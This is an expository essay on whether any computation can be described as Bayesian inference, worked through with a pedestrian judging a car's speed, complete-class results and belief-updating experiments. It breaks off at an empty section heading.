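# Can any computation be described as probabilistic inference, and can Bayesian claims about internal representations be tested?

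## What it means to say that a system represents probabilities

Bayesian inference is a method for revising degrees of belief in light of evidence. Statisticians use it to analyse data. Over the past few decades, many psychologists and neuroscientists have also adopted it as a theory of the brain, according to which perception largely consists of working out what is probably out there from noisy and ambiguous signals. Researchers now make similar claims about artificial neural networks. These claims about brains and networks presuppose that a physical system, such as a patch of cortex or a layer of a network, can represent probabilities, but people who agree about the mathematics still disagree about what representing them requires.

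*Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) introduces the subject with the example of a pedestrian who must decide whether to cross the road before an approaching car arrives. Whether it is safe to cross depends on the car's speed, which is the *hidden variable* (or latent variable) because the pedestrian cannot observe it directly. The pedestrian's *observation* is strictly a pattern of light on the retina, but to keep the arithmetic simple, we treat it as a visual impression that the car is either slow or fast. This impression is sometimes wrong, and more often so in fog.

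The pedestrian needs some assumptions to infer the car's speed from the impression. The *prior* gives the probability of each speed before the pedestrian looks. Suppose that 80% of the cars on this road are slow and 20% are fast. The *likelihood* gives the probability of the observation for each possible value of the hidden variable, here the speed. Suppose that the impression matches the true speed 90% of the time in clear air and only 60% of the time in fog. The prior and likelihood together make up a *generative model*, a joint probability distribution over the observation and the hidden variable. It is called generative because it describes how the world first produces a speed, which then produces an impression.

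Bayes' rule runs the other way, from impression back to speed:

P(speed | impression) = P(impression | speed) × P(speed) / P(impression)

Suppose the car looks slow in clear air. The joint probability that a car is fast and looks slow is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and that it is slow and looks slow is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The probability that this car is fast is therefore 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3%. If it looks slow in fog, the probability is 0.08 / 0.56, or about 14%. These results, 3% fast and 97% slow in clear air and 14% fast and 86% slow in fog, are *posteriors*, which are probability distributions over the hidden variable given the observation.

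A *point estimate* reduces a distribution to a single value. One common choice is the value with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori or *MAP estimate*, which is "slow" in both kinds of weather. But whether the pedestrian should cross also depends on how bad each outcome would be. A *loss function* measures how bad each action is in each state of the world. If the loss is 1 for waiting, 20 for crossing in front of a fast car, and 0 for crossing in front of a slow one, then the expected loss of crossing is 20 times the posterior probability that the car is fast.

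| Air | The car looks | Probability that it is fast | Expected loss of crossing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | slow | 3% | 0.5 | cross |
| Clear | fast | 69% | 13.8 | wait |
| Fog | slow | 14% | 2.9 | wait |
| Fog | fast | 27% | 5.5 | wait |

When the car looks slow, the best guess about its speed is the same in clear air and in fog, but the best action differs because the guess is less certain in fog. A pedestrian who kept only that guess, the MAP estimate, would step out both times. In *Representations of uncertainty*, Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) describe the general procedure, using utilities instead of losses: compute the posterior, average each action's utility over it, and take the action with the highest average.

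At dusk the pedestrian may not know how much haze is obscuring the view. Visibility is then a *nuisance variable*, a second unknown that affects how reliable the impression is but isn't what the pedestrian is trying to estimate. *Marginalization* deals with it by averaging over its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If clear air and fog are equally probable, a fast car looks slow with probability 0.25 (the average of 0.1 in clear air and 0.4 in fog) and a slow car looks slow with probability 0.75. Applying Bayes' rule to these averages gives a probability of about 8% that a slow-looking car is fast.

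### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that the pedestrian "represents the probability that the car is fast" could mean several things, which require very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that probabilities describe the pedestrian's behaviour. Gross, in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, illustrates this with a well-known example. Drivers tend to speed up in fog, apparently because things seem to move more slowly when seen at low contrast. A Bayesian account attributes this to a prior that favours slow speeds and a likelihood that flattens as contrast falls, so that the evidence discriminates less between speeds and the prior has more influence. The table shows the same effect in a simpler case: when a car looks fast, the MAP estimate is "fast" in clear air and "slow" in fog. The account also covers a range of other findings about motion perception that had seemed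 unrelated. But as Gross observes, it is a further claim that the visual system arrives at these results by computing as an ideal Bayesian would. One reason to doubt this further claim is that updating probabilities across a great many hypotheses takes a lot of computation.

The pedestrian could follow the rule "cross if the car looks slow and the air is clear, otherwise wait", which agrees with the last column of the table in every row and contains no prior, likelihood or posterior. Koblinger and colleagues make the general point that the best action is ultimately a function of the observation, and that a system can implement that function directly. Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, accordingly treats the likelihoods in Bayesian models of perception as "as if" constructs unless someone can identify a mechanism in the brain that combines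 the neural responses in the required way. Researchers do not always make clear whether they mean such models literally or "as if". *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (Mangalam, 2025) is a polemic, but it is hard to fault its observation that "Bayesian brain" theories range from claims that neural circuits literally implement Bayes' rule to uses of the rule as a convenient description.

A stronger claim is that the system carries a signal of its own uncertainty. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people or animals judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. They can answer and get a large reward if they are right, or opt out and get a smaller but certain one. They opt out when they are not confident, for instance when the dots appear only briefly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports comparable evidence from the language model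 Gemma 3 27B. The researchers trained *probes*, separate models that read a quantity out of a network's internal activity, on the model's activity just before it committed to an answer. This activity accounted for up to 58% of the variance in a calibrated measure of the model's confidence. The researchers concluded that such internal signals drive its decisions to abstain from answering.

A signal of this sort need not be a probability. The pedestrian might have a vague sense of poor visibility and a habit of leaving two extra seconds whenever that sense is strong. This would be a *heuristic representation of uncertainty*, an internal signal of how uncertain an estimate is, used by rules that need not follow probability theory. (It is also debatable whether the signal concerns the pedestrian's uncertainty or merely the fog that causes it.) *Is perception probabilistic?* (Rahnev, Block and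 colleagues, 2021), an exchange between two sceptics and two proponents, shows how little such a representation can require. The sceptics imagine a single-celled organism with two sensors. One responds to a molecule given off by a food, and the other to a molecule whose concentration happens to rise with the precision of the first sensor. The organism approaches when the two outputs together pass a threshold. An onlooker can describe this as "approach the food only when sure it is there", and can work out a distribution over distances to the food whose mean depends on one sensor and whose variance depends on the other. The organism's behaviour depends on both, but it has no notion of distance, and nothing inside it amounts to a probability.

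The sceptics call what this organism has "weak" probabilistic perception, and they think all the experimental evidence to date concerns only this kind. They favour the view that human perception is a best guess with some measure of uncertainty attached, though they grant that the evidence is mixed on whether people have only one interpretation available at a time. Their "strong" alternative is that the brain itself defines a probability distribution over possible states of the world, for everything that a person can perceive. Requiring this for everything seems excessive, because a brain that held a proper posterior only over the speeds of cars would already be of great interest.

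The rest of the dispute is about the claim that the system represents a probability distribution and uses it as one. The second part of this claim adds flexibility. Suppose the pedestrian is late for a train, so that waiting now carries a loss of 5. A pedestrian who has the posterior needs only to compare 2.9 with 5, and will cross in fog when the car looks slow. One who has the rule about clear air must learn another rule. Koblinger and colleagues put this flexibility first among their reasons why a brain might compute a posterior at all, given that the computation is demanding and that acting well on any one task does not require it.

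People make this strong claim about artificial networks too. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a language model trained on documents whose wording depended on a hidden variable with eight possible states. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to the posterior that an optimal observer of the same text would hold. On 1,000 further documents, the map recovered a noisy version of that posterior. Such a result bears on whether the information is present in a convenient form, but other evidence is needed to show whether later stages of the network use it as a distribution.

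### What would count as representing a distribution

Suppose that the strong claim is the one at issue. It still needs a definition, and Lippl and colleagues work through three.

On the most permissive definition, a state represents a probability distribution if an observer could infer one from it. Lippl and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires at a rate proportional to a car's speed. The rate alone looks like a point estimate, but anyone who knows how noisy the neuron is and how fast cars usually go can treat it as evidence and calculate a posterior over speeds. Similarly, if a roadside sign flashes "34" at a passing car, an engineer who knows the error of its radar can turn the number into a distribution. The uncertainty is in the engineer's model, not in the sign. Any state that carries information about something can serve as evidence in this way, so this definition makes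 every representation probabilistic, a result they call *pan-probabilism*. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?*, note that by this standard the retina already contains probabilistic information, because one can always apply Bayes' rule to its output. Experimenters can make the same mistake when they decode a posterior from a population of neurons that is only passing on its raw input, which Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call the readout fallacy.

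At the other extreme, one could require the system to represent the axioms of probability themselves: no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to one, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. A statistician represents these rules while working at a desk, but very likely not while crossing the road. Monkeys, populations of neurons and neural networks very likely don't represent them either, so this definition excludes nearly every case that prompted the question.

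It also runs together two things that philosophers have reason to keep apart. Gross contrasts being 70% confident that it is cold with believing that there is a 70% probability of its being cold. Only the belief requires the concept of probability, and young children and some animals may well have graded confidence without it. Block draws a similar line between a representation of something as red, held with a probability of 0.7, and a representation whose subject matter is itself a probability. Bayesian theories of perception do not depend on the brain having thoughts about probability. (The sceptics' "strong" perception is less demanding than it may sound in this respect: something in the brain must conform to the axioms, but the brain need not represent them.)

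The remaining approach defines what a state represents by its role in computation. Lippl and colleagues relate this to conceptual role semantics, the philosophical view that a state's meaning depends on how it figures in inference. In Haefner and colleagues' working version, a pattern of neural activity represents a probability distribution if activity can be mapped to distributions and the computations that follow are consistent with both that mapping and the rules of probability. The pedestrian's internal state therefore stands for "14% fast" if it arises from the impression and the prior roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and then affects the decision as a 14% risk should. The roadside sign does not meet this definition because no later computation uses its number as a distribution. The system does not need to contain an explicit statement of the rules or the generative model. Most experimental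 work seems to assume this definition, though rarely explicitly, because it applies to animals and networks as readily as to people and appears to allow that some of them do not represent probabilities.

The phrase "consistent with the rules of probability" is a problem because those rules determine a posterior only for a given prior and likelihood. For the pedestrian above, 14% is the correct answer in fog. Another pedestrian, who grew up in a town where only 5% of cars are fast, ought to arrive at about 3% from the same impression, and ought to cross. Crossing could be fatal on a country road, but as Lippl and colleagues argue of a similar case, the fault would lie in the prior, not in a lack of probabilistic representation. The real frequencies of fast and slow cars therefore cannot settle whether either pedestrian is reasoning probabilistically. An investigator needs to know the generative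 model that the pedestrian is actually using.

Haefner and colleagues say that a testable theory must specify it, along with the variables that the probabilities concern, the aspects of neural activity that carry them, and the aspects of the posterior that this activity captures. A theory can get even the variable wrong. *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026), which models how people retrieve words, distinguishes the probability that a system selects a given word from the probability that this word produced the sound the system heard. Only the second expresses uncertainty about what caused the input.

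But if the system need not represent its generative model, an investigator has to infer that model from the same behaviour and activity it is supposed to explain. An investigator who can choose the prior and the likelihood after the fact can find a generative model for almost any computation. The definition by role would then admit everything that pan-probabilism admits, and calling a state probabilistic would rule nothing out.

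## Why a generative model can be found for any computation

Lippl and colleagues call this problem *model indeterminacy*. Several results support the claim that some generative model fits any computation, and they differ in how much the investigator may choose. The claim is almost trivially true if the investigator can choose the prior, the likelihood and the hidden variable. But if some of these are fixed beforehand, some behaviour may not be Bayesian under any choice of the others.

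### Building the model out of the rule

Suppose that a system receives one of two inputs, x1 or x2, and puts out 0.9 for x1 and 0.2 for x2. It does not matter why. The numbers might come from a trained network, or from a table that somebody filled in at random. Now posit a hidden variable z with the values 1 and 0, and read each output as a conditional probability, q(z = 1 | x). Choose any probabilities for the inputs, say one half each, and multiply:

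p(x, z) = p(x) × q(z | x)

The result is a joint distribution over an observation and a hidden variable, which is all that a generative model has to be.

| | z = 1 | z = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| x2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

The bottom row is the prior, 0.55 for z = 1. Dividing each entry by the total of its column gives the likelihoods. Input x1 has a probability of 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818 when z = 1, and of 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.111 when z = 0. Someone who knows only the prior and these likelihoods, and who then observes x1, will calculate

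P(z = 1 | x1) = (0.818 × 0.55) / (0.818 × 0.55 + 0.111 × 0.45) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

For x2, the likelihoods are 0.182 and 0.889, and the same calculation gives 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2. The system's outputs are therefore exact posteriors.

The construction doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because dividing p(x, z) by p(x) gives back q(z | x) whatever q is. It requires every input to have a probability above zero, and the outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over the values of z. Even a system that outputs an action can meet the second requirement, if z is the action its rule prescribes and the posterior gives that action a probability of 1. The pedestrian's rule from earlier, "cross if the car looks slow and the air is clear, otherwise wait", then becomes exact inference about a variable whose values are "cross" and "wait".

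An obvious objection is that z does not stand for anything in the world. Requiring z to be the speed of the car leaves much less freedom in choosing the generative model. Under the earlier model of the road, a slow-looking car in clear air has a probability of about 3% of being fast, so a pedestrian whose internal number is 40% is not computing that posterior. To call this pedestrian Bayesian, we have to change the model, for instance by supposing that the pedestrian believes 86% of cars are fast. That belief about the road is false, but inference from a false prior is still probabilistic, as the example of the pedestrian from a slow town showed.

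Philosophers use a similar construction for a different purpose. On the standard account of learning, a person who learns that a proposition is true adopts the probabilities conditional on it. But some experiences change a person's beliefs without any proposition expressing what the person learned. *Superconditioning* (2024) handles such cases with a strategy that goes back to the probabilists Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, representing the shift from prior to posteriors as ordinary conditioning in a larger, more finely divided probability space. The paper calls the propositions used for this conditioning "formal idealizations", and they need not belong to the learner's own probability space. That may not matter for judging whether a change of mind was coherent, but it means the construction doesn't show a neuroscientist what a patch of cortex contains.

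### Objectives read as probabilities

A model built out of the rule itself looks contrived, and one might hope that natural-looking models would be harder to come by. They are not, because a great many computations minimize something. An *objective function* is a quantity that a system is adapted to minimize or maximize. (When the system minimizes it, engineers usually call it a loss. It then scores an estimate against data, whereas the pedestrian's losses scored actions against the true speed.)

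Suppose that a system picks the value of z that minimizes an objective L(z). Define

p(z) = exp(−L(z)) / C

where C is the total of exp(−L(z)) over all values of z. Because exp(−L) falls whenever L rises, the value with the lowest L is the value with the highest p. Minimizing the objective and finding the most probable value are the same operation.

The only condition is that C must be finite, since otherwise no division will make the probabilities add up to 1. Lippl and colleagues note that C is finite for objectives that grow faster than the logarithm of the error, including the squared error and the absolute error. It is infinite for an objective with a ceiling, which an engineer might use to stop one wild measurement from dominating an estimate, because exp(−L) stays at the same positive number however large the error gets. This exception does little to reduce model indeterminacy, however,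 because a car's speed has a limited range, and when z has a limited range C is finite even if the objective has a ceiling.

Averaging is the simplest case. Let three readings of a car's speed be 28, 30 and 35, and let the system report their mean, 31. The mean is the number that minimizes the sum of squared errors, which is 26 at 31 and 29 at 30 or 32. Now suppose that each reading is the true speed plus Gaussian noise, with variance σ². The probability density of the three readings, given a true speed z, is proportional to

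exp(−[(28 − z)² + (30 − z)² + (35 − z)²] / 2σ²)

This is highest where the sum of squares is lowest. If all speeds within some range were equally probable beforehand, 31 is also the MAP estimate. A different system might report the median, 30, which minimizes the sum of the absolute errors (7, compared with 8 at 31). The median is also a MAP estimate if the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian. On this reading, a clerk who takes means and a clerk who takes medians are both doing Bayesian inference with different assumptions about the noise, even if neither has ever thought about noise.

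A penalty on a model's parameters can also be interpreted as a prior. Statisticians often add such a penalty to the objective to discourage large parameter values, so that the model does not fit noise in the data. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. Since exp(−(A + B)) = exp(−A) × exp(−B), adding two terms in the objective amounts to multiplying two probabilities. The data term becomes the likelihood and the penalty becomes the prior, which is Gaussian for L2 and Laplace for L1.

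Suppose we estimate a single parameter θ from a single measurement m with a noise variance of 1. With an L2 penalty, minimizing (m − θ)²/2 + θ²/2 gives m/2, which is the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. With an L1 penalty, minimizing (m − θ)²/2 + |θ| moves m one unit towards zero, or to zero if m is less than one unit away. A measurement of 3 therefore becomes 1.5 under the L2 penalty and 2 under the L1 penalty, while a measurement of 0.8 becomes 0.4 under L2 and 0 under L1. Engineers like L1 penalties because they set unimportant parameters to exactly zero.

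It is also a sign of how little the Bayesian description has captured. A Laplace prior is continuous, so it gives zero probability to θ being exactly zero. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* prove that the posterior mean is the estimate with the lowest expected squared error. In this example, that mean is above zero. The penalized estimate matches the peak of the posterior, but the rest of the distribution may have no effect on what the system does. Even the posterior's width is arbitrary, because multiplying the whole objective by ten leaves the minimum where it was but makes a Gaussian posterior about a third as wide. The system's estimates therefore cannot show how confident it is supposed to be.

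One might think that a system with an internal signal of uncertainty would be different, because it has something for the posterior's width to correspond to. Lippl and colleagues consider a signal a that grows as visibility worsens, and a rule of thumb that leans more heavily on past experience when a is large:

estimate = (a × prior speed + measurement) / (1 + a)

If cars on this road usually go at 30 and the measurement is 40, the rule gives 38 when a = 0.25 and 32 when a = 4. Someone could hit on this rule without ever having heard of probability. But for a Gaussian prior with variance τ² and Gaussian noise with variance σ², the posterior is Gaussian too, and it peaks at

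(prior mean / τ² + measurement / σ²) / (1 / τ² + 1 / σ²)

Setting τ² = 1 and σ² = a, and multiplying top and bottom by a, turns this into the rule of thumb. (Only the ratio of the two variances matters, so a wider prior with proportionately more noise would do as well.)

The rule doesn't have to be sensible to match Bayesian inference. If the weight on past experience is any number w between 0 and 1, the estimate is Bayesian for a noise variance of w / (1 − w) times the prior variance. For example, a pedestrian who gives past experience a weight of 0.8 in clear air and 0.2 in fog has the weights backwards, but the estimates are still Bayesian under a model in which fog makes measurements sixteen times more precise. A rule that overshoots, such as one that reports 42 when the usual speed is 30 and the measurement is 40, does not fit this family of models, since no weight between 0 and 1 produces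 that estimate. It does fit other models, including the one built directly from the rule.

### Why watching the computation does not settle it

Lippl and colleagues argue that, at least for computations that optimize an objective, examining a system's internals as well as its inputs and outputs does not help to show whether it computes with probabilities or merely minimizes errors. The logarithm of the posterior is −L(z) − log C, where L is the objective and C does not depend on z. The slope of the log posterior is therefore the slope of the objective with its sign reversed.

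A system can find the mean of the same three speed readings in small steps by minimizing an objective, half the sum of squared errors. It starts at 28, where the slope of the objective is −9. At each step it moves against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size, so it goes to 28.9, then 29.53, then about 29.97. A second system climbs the log posterior under Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. It starts at 28 with a slope of +9, moves up the slope by a tenth of its size, and passes through the same values. An experimenter who recorded every intermediate estimate in both systems would have two identical recordings. Neurons whose activity tracks the objective also track the log posterior, up to a sign and a constant.

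Some proponents of the Bayesian brain accept all of this but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that every objective function is ultimately about probability because what a system minimizes is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of what it observes. Anything optimized for an objective should therefore count as probabilistic. Lippl and colleagues reply that this view is consistent and can be useful for building models, but that it yields no prediction a non-probabilistic account could not also explain. Their reply seems right, at least on this point, because if every optimizer is Bayesian by definition, finding that the brain is Bayesian shows only that it optimizes something.

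### When only the prior is free

The constructions above choose the likelihood to suit the rule. Abraham Wald's classical theorem in statistics applies when the likelihood and the loss function are given and only the prior can be chosen. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) treats the case of finitely many distributions and decisions. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* gives the definitions the theorem needs, for finitely many states of the world, observations and actions.

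A *decision rule* assigns each observation an action, or probabilities for choosing among the actions. Its *risk* in a given state is its expected loss over the observations that state may produce. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule has risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. A *Bayes rule* for a given prior minimizes the average risk, with the states weighted by that prior. The complete class theorem is that, in this finite setting, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.

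Suppose the pedestrian is in a light mist and only has to guess whether a car is slow or fast. The pedestrian's impression of the car's speed is right 80% of the time, and a wrong guess has a loss of 1.

| Rule | Risk if the car is slow | Risk if the car is fast | Bayesian if the prior probability of "slow" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the impression | 0.2 | 0.2 | between 20% and 80% |
| Always guess "slow" | 0 | 1 | 80% or more |
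| Always guess "fast" | 1 | 0 | 20% or less |
| Guess the opposite of the impression | 0.8 | 0.8 | nothing: no prior works |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. When the car looks slow, "slow" is the better guess if 0.8 times its prior probability exceeds 0.2 times the prior probability of "fast", that is, if the prior for "slow" is above 20%. When the car looks fast, "slow" is the better guess only if its prior is above 80%. Contradicting the impression every time would therefore require a prior for "slow" that is both at most 20% and at least 80%, which is impossible. Always contradicting the impression is also inadmissible, because always following it has a lower risk in both states.

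This example shows the geometry behind the proof. Each rule can be plotted as a point, with its risk for a slow car on one axis and its risk for a fast car on the other. Choosing between rules at random produces all the points in between, so the available risks fill a solid shape without dents, here a quadrilateral with the four rules at its corners. An admissible rule lies on the part of the boundary that faces zero risk. Through any point there, one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole shape on the side away from zero risk. The line's slope gives the relative weights of the two states. Neither weight is negative, and once scaled to add up to 1, they form a prior under which no rule has a lower average risk than the admissible one. With more states, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart.

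Lippl and colleagues summarize the theorem as covering any decision rule that is not suboptimal in every possible state. Taken literally, this is too narrow, because the theorem also covers some rules that are suboptimal in every state. Following the impression is one example. Always guessing "slow" would be better if the car is slow, and always guessing "fast" would be better if it is fast, but following the impression still counts as Bayesian because no single alternative does better in both states. Such cases make the theorem interesting. A rule that is optimal in one particular state hardly needs a theorem, because it is a Bayes rule for anyone who is certain of that state.

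Once the likelihood and the loss are fixed, the theorem rules out some decision rules. In an example from *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, someone draws a ball from one of two urns and has to say which urn it came from. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The loss is 10 for wrongly saying "urn 2" and 6 for wrongly saying "urn 1". Without randomizing there are eight possible rules, since each of the three colours can lead to either answer. The four admissible rules say "urn 1" for no colour, for green only, for green and blue, or for all three. They follow the order in which the colours favour urn 1, which is green, then blue, then red. The other four violate this order, and no prior makes any of them a Bayes rule. One of them says "urn 1" for red and green but "urn 2" for blue, although red is stronger evidence for urn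 2 than blue is. Its risk is 2 if the ball came from urn 1 and 3.6 if it came from urn 2. Saying "urn 1" for blue and green instead lowers the first risk to 1 and leaves the second at 3.6.

Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state some probability. If the prior excludes a state, losses there are not counted, so the rule may do worse in that state than it needs to. With infinitely many states, the theorem itself has to be loosened. For example, reporting a measurement unchanged is the limit of the Gaussian formula as the prior's variance grows to infinity, but no probability distribution corresponds to that limit.

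The theorem adds to the case for model indeterminacy by showing that a free choice of prior is enough to accommodate every rule that is not plainly wasteful. It excludes the other rules only relative to the assumed likelihood. If the pedestrian believes that impressions in mist are right 20% of the time, guessing the opposite becomes sensible, and it is a Bayes rule for any prior between 20% and 80%. Once both prior and likelihood are open, the only behaviour still excluded is an action that would be a poor choice under any belief, such as lying down in the road when the loss from doing so exceeds that of waiting whether the car is fast or slow. A different loss function would accommodate that action too.

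### When the beliefs are known and the likelihood is not

Economists face the same difficulty in experiments on beliefs. They can record people's priors and posteriors by asking for their probabilities before and after giving them some information, but they usually don't observe how probable each person thought that information was in each state. People may distrust the instructions, misread them, or suspect a trick.

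In *Experiments on decisions under uncertainty* (2016), the economists Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv found that any behaviour is consistent with Bayes' rule if nothing restricts how subjects understand the experiment. This includes behaviour that looks like overconfidence or an excessive reluctance to change one's mind.

When the prior and posteriors are both known, a generative model can be found only under a certain condition. Noor and Yang (2026) state in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* that Bayes' rule can account for a person's beliefs if the prior lies in the relative interior of the convex hull of the posteriors. This means that the prior must be a weighted average of the observed posteriors, with a positive weight on every one. The weights are the probabilities the person assigned to the signals, which need not match the signals' real frequencies. In the system with outputs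 of 0.9 and 0.2, equal weights on the two inputs produced a prior of 0.55. If the prior is known to be 0.3, a weight of one seventh on x1 produces it, and a suitable weight can be found for any other prior strictly between 0.2 and 0.9. A prior of 0.95 is impossible because no average of 0.9 and 0.2 is that high.

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, showed that even this condition rests on a further assumption, namely that the signals people consider possible are the same ones that can actually occur. In Molavi's example the members of a large group all begin by giving some hypothesis a probability of 0.5. Then a quarter of them move to 0.8 and the rest become certain that it is true. Everyone has moved the same way, and no weighted average of 0.8 and 1 is as low as 0.5. It looks as if these people cannot be Bayesians, since anyone who was sure to become more confident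 should have been more confident already. But suppose that they also thought a third signal possible:

| | Signal that leads to 0.8 | Signal that leads to certainty | Signal that never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hypothesis false | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, as the prior requires. The first signal gives a posterior of 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8, and the second gives a posterior of 1. Each person had assigned a probability of about 44% to receiving proof that the hypothesis was false. Everyone's confidence rose because no one received that proof.

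Molavi proved that this manoeuvre always works when there are finitely many states and the prior gives each of them some probability, so any distribution of posteriors is then consistent with Bayes' rule. If the prior gives some state no probability, the posteriors must do so too, and that is the only restriction. This holds even though the analyst observes everyone's beliefs without error, in a large population of people who start out alike and use the same rule. A little more can be tested when there are infinitely many states. *Misspecified Bayesianism*, a later version of the paper, reports that the prior can then rule out posteriors with heavier tails, which give relatively more probability to extreme values.

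What Bayes' rule excludes in this setting therefore depends on what the analyst assumes people know about the signals.

| What people must be right about | What Bayes' rule then requires, for finitely many states | Molavi's example |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the signals they receive were possible | No posterior revives a state that the prior excluded | passes |
| Which signals can occur | The prior is an average of the posteriors, with a positive weight on each | fails |
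| How often each signal occurs | The prior equals the actual average of the posteriors | fails |

The last row of the table is a demanding test. It tests both whether people have an accurate model of their evidence and whether they use Bayes' rule, so failing it does not reveal which of the two went wrong. Lippl and colleagues object on similar grounds to defining probabilistic representation by an optimal model. Chess, for example, involves no chance, yet a player who cannot calculate every line has to treat the opponent's reply as uncertain. Probability is useful here precisely because the player's grasp of the situation is imperfect. They also point out that the standard arguments for obeying the probability axioms require beliefs to be consistent with one another, not to match the world. One such argument, the Dutch book argument, shows that someone who violates the axioms will accept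 a set of bets that is sure to lose.

Two less drastic remedies restore some testable content. Shmaya and Yariv found that standard updating has testable implications when the experimental procedure limits what subjects can plausibly suppose, for instance by generating the information during the experiment. The other remedy is to collect more data from each person. In *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser (2024) supplement a person's updating rule with the person's forecast of their own later beliefs. They derive the conditions under which some wrong but Bayesian model accounts for both, and show that the rule and forecast together then identify that model uniquely. In Molavi's example, one would ask the group beforehand how likely they were to end up certain that the hypothesis was false. An answer of about 44% would be consistent with the table, but an answer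 of zero would not.

Noor and Yang restrict the model itself. They think an analyst's ability to explain away violations should be limited, so they allow only one departure from the stated likelihoods: a person may suspect that the signal came from another source. In their example, a relative sends a text message asking for money with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise. An acquaintance does so with probability 0.0002 when in need and 0.0001 otherwise. Both ratios are two to one, so a reader who starts from even odds and trusts the sender completely should put the chance of real need at 67% in either case. If there is a 1% chance that the text comes from a swindler, who always asks for money, the probability of need is still 66% after the relative's message but barely above 50% after the acquaintance's, because a message that appears to be from the acquaintance is much more likely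 to come from a swindler than from the acquaintance.

An analyst who assumed complete trust would record this as a failure to update properly. It counts as Bayesian in Noor and Yang's model, but not all behavior does. The model keeps several other properties of Bayesian updating. One is that someone who prefers one option to another whichever of two sources produced the signal must still prefer it when they don't know which source did. An older and widely used description of biased updating, by the economist David Grether, can violate this requirement. Noor and Yang's model requires more data, since the analyst has to see how the same person responds to many different sources. Observing a system over a sequence of signals adds further constraints, because each posterior has to serve as the next prior.

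### A description that exists and a model that the system uses

Each of these results starts with a rule or a record of beliefs and proves that there is a prior, a likelihood or both under which it is Bayesian. This does not show that the system contains such a model. Nor can we simply look for the model among the system's physical parts. Haefner and colleagues observe that the causal diagram of the physical mechanism contains no posteriors even when a theory of inference is correct, and that the inferential steps are an abstract interpretation of the activity. We therefore cannot count the absence of a labelled "posterior" among the neurons as evidence against the theory, or the possibility of applying that label as evidence for it.

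The existence proofs also put no limit on how complicated the model may be. The direct construction includes the system's rule, q(z | x), as one of its two factors, so a full description of the model is at least as long as a description of the rule. For a rule without any pattern over 100 binary inputs, that means about 10³⁰ separate numbers. A Bayesian account is useful when a few assumptions explain many observations, as when a single prior for slow speeds accounts for many illusions of motion. Whether this happens depends on the particular model and data, and none of the theorems guarantees it.

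A model of this kind also predicts nothing. If the system that output 0.9 for x1 and 0.2 for x2 receives a third input, x3, the model built from the first two does not predict the output. Whether the system outputs 0.01 or 0.99, another row can be added to the table to fit the result. A model chosen beforehand can be tested. Suppose an investigator sees the estimate of 38 at a = 0.25, with a usual speed of 30 and a measurement of 40, and commits to a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1 and a noise variance equal to a. The model then predicts an estimate of 32 at a = 4. If the system reports 36, that model is wrong. The investigator can keep the Bayesian description by changing the noise variance at this level of fog from 4 to 0.67, but the figure of 0.67 comes from the same observation it is supposed to explain.

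## When different Bayesian models fit the same data

Committing to a model before seeing the data makes it possible for the data to contradict it. Even if the model fits, we still may not know which prior the system has, because a model with a different prior might have fitted equally well. A class of models is *falsifiable* if some possible data would contradict every model in it, and *identifiable* if the data could in principle single out one of them. Complaints that Bayesian models are too flexible often confuse these two properties, but a class can have either without the other.

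Suppose we know how reliable the pedestrian's impressions are, and we ask them for the probability that a car that looks slow in fog is fast. An answer of 14% implies a prior of 20%, and an answer of 40% implies a prior of 50%. Every answer between 0 and 100% corresponds to exactly one prior, so the class of models is identifiable, but no answer could refute it. Asking the same question about clear air makes the class falsifiable. A pedestrian who answered 40% for fog should answer 10% for clear air, because their prior is 50%. If they answer 30% instead, no single prior fits both answers.

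Suppose we don't specify the prior of the pedestrian who guesses "slow" or "fast" in light mist, or how bad each kind of mistake is. The resulting class of models is still falsifiable, because it rules out always guessing the opposite of the impression. But a pedestrian who thinks 20% of cars are fast, and minds missing a fast car four times as much as missing a slow one, guesses exactly like a pedestrian who thinks half of them are fast and minds both mistakes equally. We therefore can't distinguish the two from their guesses, however many we observe.

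*Identifiability and Falsifiability* (Cademartori, 2023) treats the two as separate challenges for statisticians who make their models more complex, and shows that sufficiently constraining priors can limit the problems that a more complex likelihood causes. When the model describes an observer, the observer's prior is also unknown, so the constraints have to come from the experiment or from independent knowledge of the observer.

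### How prior, likelihood and loss trade off

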